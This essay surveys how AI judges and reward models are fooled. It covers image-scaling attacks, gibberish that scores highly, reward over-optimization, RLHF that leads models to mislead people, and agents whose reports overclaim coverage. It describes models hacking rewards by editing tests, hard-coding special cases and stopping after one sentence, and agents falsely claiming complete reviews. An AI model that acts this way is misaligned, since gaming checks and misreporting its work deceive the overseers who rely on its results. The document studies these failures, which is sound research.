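Random views make the search harder. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally required a larger alteration, and some of their alterations were noticeable, although the objects remained recognizable. If the views vary enough, the search fails altogether. For example, replacing every pixel with a random value would erase any alteration, but it would also make the picture useless to the judge.

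### Shrinking a picture before judging it

Image networks usually accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, for example, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so developers shrink larger pictures first. Shrinking is literally a projection, because the network receives only the smaller picture.

Some methods for shrinking images use very few of the original pixels. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a method reduces a row of nine pixels to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth original pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six original pixels don't affect the result, so they are unseen parts of the picture.

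The share of pixels that a method uses depends on two numbers. The scaling ratio, β, is how many times smaller the picture becomes in each direction. The kernel width, σ, is how many neighboring pixels the method combines in each direction. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share is at most

σ² / β².

A method that copies single pixels has σ = 1, so when it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it uses at most one pixel in 16. The network receives only those pixels, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the others. Quiring and colleagues show a picture of a cat that becomes a picture of a dog when the TensorFlow library shrinks it.

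The network makes no mistake here, because the small picture does show a dog. The fault is in the projection that produces the small picture, so a better judge wouldn't help. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the problem would remain even if networks were immune to ordinary adversarial examples.

The simplest defence is area scaling, which gives each new pixel the average of the whole block it replaces. An attacker must then change much of the large picture to change the small one. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks specifically against area scaling. These could still control the small picture, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the manipulation was obvious in every case.

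Their second defense works with any shrinking method. It finds the pixels that the method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbors, excluding any neighbors that the method also uses. This restored the network's original answer for at least 99.6 percent of the manipulated pictures and left it unchanged for about 99 percent of ordinary ones. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) likewise found that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, removed the problem but lowered performance by a couple of percent.

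Defences against adversarial inputs rarely succeed so completely. Quiring and colleagues attribute this success to the simplicity of scaling, which people can analyze fully, unlike a large network. But area scaling still discards detail. Swapping a black pixel and a white one within a block doesn't change the block's average, so images with different fine patterns can still produce the same small picture.

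### Gibberish with high scores

Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

The researchers trained a language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the only signal. Before scoring, a fixed rule swapped the pieces of the language model's text for other pieces, so the reward model received nonsense. Training then found which nonsense scored highest. The researchers tried two replacement rules on each reward model and compared the results with answers from GPT-5 and random text.

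| Text | Mean score, Llama version | Mean score, Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random text | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, first rule | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, second rule | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The test used 100 questions with eight responses to each. For the Llama version, 97.6 percent of responses under the first rule and all 800 under the second scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. For the Qwen version, the figures were 97.9 and 92.9 percent. The winning texts were repeated fragments of code and words from several languages.

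Random text scored badly, so these reward models don't give high scores to nonsense in general. Before training, responses under the second rule averaged −18.15 with the Llama version, and only about 1 percent scored higher than GPT-5. The high scores come from particular patterns that are very rare among all possible texts.

In one experiment, the researchers tested a shortened version of the gibberish. The first 1,792 of its 2,048 pieces of text scored only about 7, while the full version scored above 30. The researchers attribute the difference to length, but shortening the text also removed its ending, so something in the last 256 pieces could be responsible instead.

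### Deliberate search and ordinary training

Deliberate searches often rely on access that ordinary training doesn't need. Athalye and colleagues used the classifier's gradients, while reinforcement learning needs only scores. Zhang and colleagues also used only scores, so keeping a reward model's internals secret wouldn't have stopped them.

An image search usually has to stay close to a real picture, while a policy can change its output completely. But training starts from a model that writes ordinary language, and developers often penalize it for moving far from that starting point. Zhang and colleagues replaced this penalty with rules that led the search to texts an ordinary policy would hardly ever produce. Their result shows that the errors exist, but not that normal training would find them.

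*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) makes the same point about strings found with gradients, which are too improbable for a real policy ever to sample. But judges also make errors on ordinary text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35 percent of responses that consisted only of punctuation, such as a colon. Judges retrained to resist such responses accepted almost none. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a policy learned this kind of trick on its own during training and ended up writing little more than the opening words of a solution.

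*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. First they used gradients to find short additions that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Then they trained a small language model in the ordinary way, using the same kind of judge as the reward.

| Judge | Flawed solutions, before and after adding 100 tokens | Reward after ordinary training | Correct answers during training |
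|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 → 0.95 | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 → 0.44 | 1.0 | Fell to 0% |

The gradient search failed completely against the Qwen judge, but ordinary training found a way to fool it within 100 steps. The policy learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This judge looks for the first wrong step, and a solution that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong steps. The sorting program that always returned an empty list passed its test for the same reason.

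A judge that a deliberate search fails to fool may therefore still be a poor training reward. The gradient search could only add text to a flawed solution, so it could not have discovered that leaving out the mathematics would work. The experiment provides less evidence about how much mathematical ability the small model lost, because the problems came from a difficult competition and the model could solve few of them to begin with.

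The policy trained with the Skywork judge wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded them without changing the mathematics, the average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so style alone accounted for about 43 percent of the gain.

A limit on how far a policy may move offers some protection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a bound. Let d be the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and let M be the width of the range in which the judge's errors lie. The average amount by which the judge overrates the policy can then change by at most

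M · √(d/2).

If scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, and a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.2. But policies that move farther aren't always overrated more. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely at first and all are worthless, but the judge gives the second one a score of 1. One policy shifts towards the first output and has a divergence of 0.280, but is overrated by 0.15. Another makes the second output slightly more common and is overrated by 0.40, with a divergence of 0.013.

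### Whether reward hacking is the same phenomenon

The main argument for treating adversarial examples and reward hacking as the same problem is that both raise a frozen judge's score by finding its errors, and neither requires the optimizer to know that they are errors. Wahi extends this argument to choosing the best of several samples and to rewriting prompts, which can exploit the same faulty score as training does. The comparison also has practical uses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats reward hacking as a contest against an adversarial reward and trains policies to do well in the worst case. In several environments, these policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with earlier methods.

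One argument against this is that most reward hacking does not look like gibberish. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as the result of making decisions with an incorrect model of what people want, and gives repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers as examples. These errors are common in ordinary text, so training can reach them in small steps.

A more basic objection to the comparison is that a person given the same view as the judge may make the same mistake. An ordinary adversarial example is an error because a person looking at the picture gives a different answer. But a person shown only the back view of a dog with two faces may also find nothing wrong with it, and people approved the clips of the robot hand. The comparison therefore holds for differences that are in the view but that the judge doesn't register, where a more robust judge can help. It fails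 for parts and relations that the judge can't see, because even a perfect judge of each view would give the wrong score.

We can tell which kind a case belongs to by showing a careful person exactly what the judge received. When the policy only announced a solution, anyone who read its one sentence could tell that it contained no mathematics, so that failure is an unregistered difference.

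## Language models trained with a judge that lacks the source text

A summary can be clear, detailed and wrong, and someone who hasn't read the original may have no way to tell. A judge that receives only the summary cannot check it against the source. The same problem arises when a judge grades an answer about a story without the story, or a citation of a court case without the case. But reward models also make errors when nothing is missing from their input, so it helps to know what effects those errors have on their own.

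### Over-optimization with nothing missing

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization can raise a frozen reward model's score before the answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, then froze each one and optimized a language model's answers against it. They treated the gold score of those answers as their true value.

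The frozen model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors pull it back down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. In an invented example of best-of-N selection with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. For best-of-N, d² = log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples per question, and the gain would vanish only at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Gao and colleagues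 chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, and the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length stops helping. Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the reward model's score is then a gain in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly but doesn't fall.

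The smaller models received the same text as the gold model and made errors because of their limited size and data, so these curves don't measure the effect of missing views. Larger reward models and more comparisons therefore reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between people's labels and what people want, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. If the gold model had also lacked a source text, its score could have kept rising while the answers got worse.

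Gao and colleagues' formula also implies that if developers train a new reward model k times during training, the final gold score should be higher by β·d·log k than with a frozen one. This assumes that each new reward model behaves like the first, and they didn't test it.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified cases in which the true value, instead of rising and then falling, keeps rising, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The pattern depends on which outputs the judge overrates. If it overrates all outputs equally, it still ranks them correctly, and optimizing the score does no harm.

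Wahi also describes a system in which an automatic prompt revision copied vocabulary that a judge tended to approve. The judge then approved 80.0 percent of explanations, up from 23.1 percent, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

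√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimization, which may then exploit errors. The researchers tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fit almost as well.

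More data therefore helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N selection and a mathematical reweighting of samples, so they haven't shown that the rule holds when a policy is trained. Their gold model also received the same text as the reward models, so the rule describes judge error in general, as the 2022 curves do.

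### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

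The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from this task, and the other on general preferences from ChatBotArena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This was meant to imitate people in a pilot study, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, although each problem had 34 tests on average.

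People then judged outputs for 250 problems in each task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

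| Task and training reward | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The underlying rates show that the increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 60 percent in both cases. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation, since the model looked better to people and they overrated it more.

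Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and some of its arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, but its programs were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3 percent and was clear enough for people to find the error.

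The evaluators had the passage but probably not enough time to read it. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words. Finishing it in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. In effect, the evaluators judged the argument and whatever part of the passage they managed to check.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became correct more often, and false positives increased far less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

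### What the judge and the policy received

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that neither reward model for the reading task had received the passage during training. Each received the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, so it could favor arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them against the passage.

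The policy also lacked most of the story, because the code gave it only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged the shortened one insufficient to answer 88.6 percent of the training questions and 86.4 percent of the validation questions. These figures are estimates, since GPT-4o answered only 95 and 92 percent of the questions correctly, respectively, with the full text.

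The original paper doesn't make clear whether the reward model received the passage. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, and the policy did receive part of it.

The shortened copy matters because a policy can raise its score either by choosing the right answer more often or by arguing better for whatever it chooses. Suppose a judge without the story accepts 60 percent of arguments for right answers and 50 percent of arguments for wrong ones, because right answers are slightly easier to support. A policy that guesses will have 55 percent of its arguments accepted. A policy that can read the whole story can raise this to 60 percent by always choosing the right answer, but one that sees only the shortened copy can improve almost only by arguing better. The original experiment therefore removed most of the policy's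 ability to find the right answer, as well as most of the judge's ability to reward right answers.

### What the re-examination changed

Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original training with the general reward model. The reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The policy had learned to give the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of its answers. The researchers then gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, which required a newer model that could process longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

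They number these changes inconsistently, but their descriptions make it clear which changes each run included.

| Run | Model | Story given to judge | Story given to policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2 | None | First 482 tokens | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| New model and prompts | Llama 3.1 | None | Shortened | No hacking by their definition, accuracy close to guessing |
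| New model, prompts and full story | Llama 3.1 | All | All | Reward rose, accuracy rose above 70% |

Access to the story made a large difference to accuracy between the last two runs, but the judge and the policy gained access together. The policy may have done better because it could find the right answers, because the judge could recognize them, or both. It is also uncertain how much accuracy improved during training, because Chandna and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 36 percent in one place and 49 percent in another.

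Hacking disappeared in the second run even though the judge still had no story and the policy still had only a shortened one, so supplying the story can't be what stopped it. The new model or the new prompts could be responsible, and Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate their effects. They also adjusted the learning rate and the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point and could reduce hacking by itself. In their summary, they attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing and shortened passages, but the second run contradicts this.

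Whether hacking disappeared also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count hacking only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. With two answers to choose from, accuracy starts near 50 percent, and it fell only slightly even in the original set-up. If the reward rose in the middle run while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was still raising its score without raising the true value.

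The re-examination covers only one of the three original settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they found the same gap there. In programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. This could encourage dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They also didn't repeat the human study, and nobody has tested whether people would accept more of the model's wrong answers, which are about 30 percent of the total, after the corrected training.

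### The original researchers' reply

Wen and colleagues responded to both main criticisms, that they had induced the misleading behavior themselves and that their set-up was unrealistic. To the first, they replied that they deliberately used flawed rewards to imitate flawed supervision, but did not intend the model to deceive people. They never prompted it to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that using a reward that can be hacked doesn't by itself mean intentionally producing misbehavior, since ordinary models of human preferences can be hacked too.

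They also argue that their reward models differed enough from the human evaluators for the effect on people to count as unintended. In the reading task, the reward models lacked information, and the policy learned to persuade people with selected evidence. In the programming task, the reward imitated people with little time to write tests, and the policy learned to write obscure programs that passed the tests people wrote.

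The researchers say popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They agree that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, but think many others may not. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. Earlier experiments had also used judges without the full story, and the researchers say they didn't mean to put the judge at an unfair disadvantage. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line differently. They consider it valuable to study how details such as cut-off inputs affect whether a model deceives people.

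Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had help, including a tool that checked whether quotations came from the story. A policy can invent quotations without penalty if the judge lacks this tool.

The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the policy. Many real judges can't read everything, and a 2026 survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues lists limited context windows among the reasons that evaluators lose information. But a limit on what the judge can read doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The dispute over intention matters less here, because withholding the story has the same effect on training whether it was a design choice or a bug.

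### Summaries that people judged without the book

OpenAI faced a similar problem when it trained a model to summarize novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) estimated that having people read each book in full would make each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive. OpenAI instead divided each book into about 200 short sections. A version of GPT-3 summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. People compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. When people judged a summary of other summaries, they checked it only against those summaries, not against the book.

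A local error can survive this process. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only a short section and described a marriage proposal. A judge who saw the same section could easily accept that description. At the next level, the mistaken summary becomes the source, so a judge there would have to treat the proposal as accurate.

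Wu and colleagues also describe a relation across chapters that section summaries can miss. Resentment, for example, may build up through details in many chapters, each too minor to include in a section summary. Every section summary could then be accurate while the summary of the book misses a major theme.

Two people read each of 40 popular books and rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. The ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated from level to level. But the largest model did significantly better on whole books after reinforcement learning than after training only to imitate human-written summaries. Training on judgments made without the book therefore didn't make the summaries worse overall.

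That comparison gives reinforcement learning an advantage, because the models trained with it also trained on more data. Wu and colleagues also kept updating the judge with new comparisons as the model changed. Extra training at the higher levels, where people were farthest from the original text, brought no clear improvement, but the researchers had several possible explanations.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a content-moderation system in which one model summarizes a post and a second, the judge, decides from the summary alone whether the post breaks the rules. The summarizer earns a reward when this decision matches the correct label, so a summary that leads the judge to a wrong decision loses reward. But the reward depends only on the decision, so a summary with invented details could still earn it if the decision was correct.

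### A judge that checks only the form of a citation

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged citations. A program checked whether each citation had the right form, but didn't look it up in a database of cases. After training, the number of matches to the citation pattern rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer.

In 84 evaluation examples, the program found 12 case names, and all of them passed the check. Five of the 12 were *Boxx v. Long*, which suggests a memorized pattern. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some names that look invented may be real, because the program keeps only one word for each party and would shorten *International Shoe v. Washington* to *Shoe v. Washington*. The experiment shows that the policy learned to produce what the judge could check. To find out how many of the citations are false, one would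 have to compare them with a case database, which the judge lacked.

### Separating the judge's missing source from the policy's

The reading experiments did not test the most informative combination, in which the policy has the whole story and the judge has none of it. If accuracy stayed near 50 percent in that setup and rose once the judge also received the story, the judge's lack of the source text would be the cause of the failure. If accuracy rose while the judge still lacked the story, the shortened copy given to the policy would explain much of the original failure.

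*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the closest existing experiment. The policy read full stories from QuALITY, while the judge could read only the parts that the policy quoted. When a model argued alone, becoming more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate. Training models to debate an opponent did, which rules out the judge's limited view of the story as the explanation for the lone model's result. But the researchers assigned the lone model the wrong answer half of the time, so it couldn't raise its score by choosing the right one.

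Missing context is therefore a well-supported reason why training may fail to improve accuracy, since a judge can't reliably reward answers for matching a source it doesn't have. The evidence that missing context reduces accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy declined only slightly in the original runs, and the decline went away even though the story was still missing. The increase in wrong answers that people accepted is larger and potentially more serious, but measuring how much of it comes from the judge's missing source would require a new human study that holds the policy's access to the story fixed.

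## Working agents whose reports claim more than they did

Just as a judge grading a summary may not have the book, a judge grading a working agent usually doesn't see the files it opened, the commands it ran or the results that came back. That record can run to hundreds of steps, and most users don't read it. They rely instead on the agent's closing report and the results of automatic tests, which are much shorter.

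The agent writes the closing report, a case that Lang and colleagues' theorem on partial observation does not cover. The report may fail to mention that the agent skipped a step, or it may describe a step that never happened. Tests run the finished program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Their results are harder to distort with a false account, but they don't cover other inputs, how readable the code is, or how the agent arrived at it.

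### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had read. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. In each task, the agent reviews a set of files and explains how it scoped the review. The files fit within every model's context window, so an agent could have read them all.

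Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. They also counted lines read by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent delegates work to.

Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files. In 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

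| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Of these, claimed a complete review | Of these, claimed it or left the gap undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 85% |
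| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 96% |

The last column combines two different behaviors. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed there was none. A careful user might question a report that doesn't mention coverage, but has less reason to question one that says the agent read everything.

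The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each task and recorded which lines revealed them.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left a file untouched and didn't disclose it | 42.0% |
| Left a file untouched and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left a file untouched and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came from incomplete reading. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8 percent of the others. The false claim itself didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more. It does harm afterwards, by giving the user no reason to look again. The miss rates pool tasks of unequal difficulty, and admissions were more common in the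 proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

Touching every file was itself a low bar. Among the runs that met it, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines.

In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. More reviews were complete when subagents were required. But depending on the model, 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when subagents were prohibited. That doesn't establish that delegation makes agents less honest, because the reviews it helped complete may have been the ones in which the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap.

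The rates apply to long, demanding reviews, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, though that count isn't specific to false reports.

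### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the judges instead of the agents. A scripted agent at a simulated customer-support desk verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. Mohammadi gave the judges 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by changing one step of a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility and still send the customer the usual message.

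One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the reply. Depending on the type of fault, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these 200 runs, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it had received identical text. Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination,

share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged,

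which was zero for all four types of fault. The judge was responding to the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correctly handled full-price refunds and none of 50 correct escalations in three other kinds of case. When Mohammadi ran the judge again on newer software, it flagged only 20 to 26 percent of the faults, and paired discrimination was still zero.

The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. This setup changed both what the model saw and what it was told to do, so Mohammadi also tested each change separately. Telling the model to check each step while showing it only the reply did not help. Showing it every step while asking only about the reply gave a paired discrimination of 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it also had to check the steps.

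Neither judge was good at checking the reply. In another 50 runs, every step was correct but the reply contained an invented statement, such as a claim that the agent had also canceled a subscription. Paired discrimination was 0.16 for the reply-only judge and 0.18 for the step judge. The reply-only judge had no record to compare with the statement, and the step judge had the record but rarely made the comparison. In the subscription case, the step judge went through all six steps, found them correct and approved the run. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented statement and accepted it.

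The step judge's few successes may not have come from checking either. Of the four invented sentences Mohammadi used, it caught an apology that offered a voucher in all 8 runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Asking the model to judge the reply with all the steps in view raised paired discrimination only to 0.26.

Most of these figures come from one small model and one simulated desk, and stronger judges might check replies much better. The zero applies more generally, to any judge that receives only the request and the reply, but not to one that can choose further evidence to inspect. How often it matters depends on how often real faults leave the reply unchanged. Mohammadi also let a language model run the desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which affected the reply. The reply-only judge flagged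 11 of them and the step judge flagged 6, but the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that passed the checker, while the step judge flagged 4.

### Tests as an excerpt of the specification

A specification covers every input a program might receive, but tests cover only some of them. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and the tests check 7, 10 and 13. A correct function passes, but so does one that answers "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else. The output is the function's behavior on all numbers, but the judge sees only its behavior on these three, and an agent that can read the tests knows which three they are.

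*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents build when the tests they can see cover only part of the specification. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests might select, join and group records one operation at a time, and a hidden test might need all three in one query.

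Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. As a program grows, separate tests cover a smaller share of what can go wrong. For example, a program with 30 features has 435 possible pairs of features and 4,060 groups of three, while the average task had only 59 visible tests.

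One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test inputs. Other failures were less blatant, with features that worked alone but didn't share information, a relation the judge didn't see. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because an agent that honestly tried to build a coherent database and failed would leave the same gap. Weaker models did have larger gaps.

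Tests in ordinary software projects are also incomplete. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a change. The grader then runs one set of tests the change should fix and another it should not break.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which they passed the tests. Roughly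 half of the changes that passed would not have been merged.

The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original problem. Tests don't measure style, but these tests are supposed to catch the other two. The gap shows how much passing tests can overstate the quality of work. METR doesn't interpret it as a limit on what agents can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also isn't evidence of cheating, since the models worked from the problem description and not from the grader's tests.

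Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with deliberate conflicts of this kind. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test expects a wrong answer, for instance that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The instructions give the specification priority, so any program that passes the tests violates it.

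GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9 percent of those based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others added a special case for the number 7, built objects that count as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to the function so that the function could return a different answer the second time.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench version with newer Claude models in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 43 percent of the one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 3.3 percent. None passed a conflicting task. The prompts and tools differed from those used for the 2025 figures, so the two sets of rates can't be compared to show a trend. All 55 cheats used special cases, and in 16 of them the model wrote the special case before running any tests, so repeated failure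 wasn't necessary to provoke cheating.

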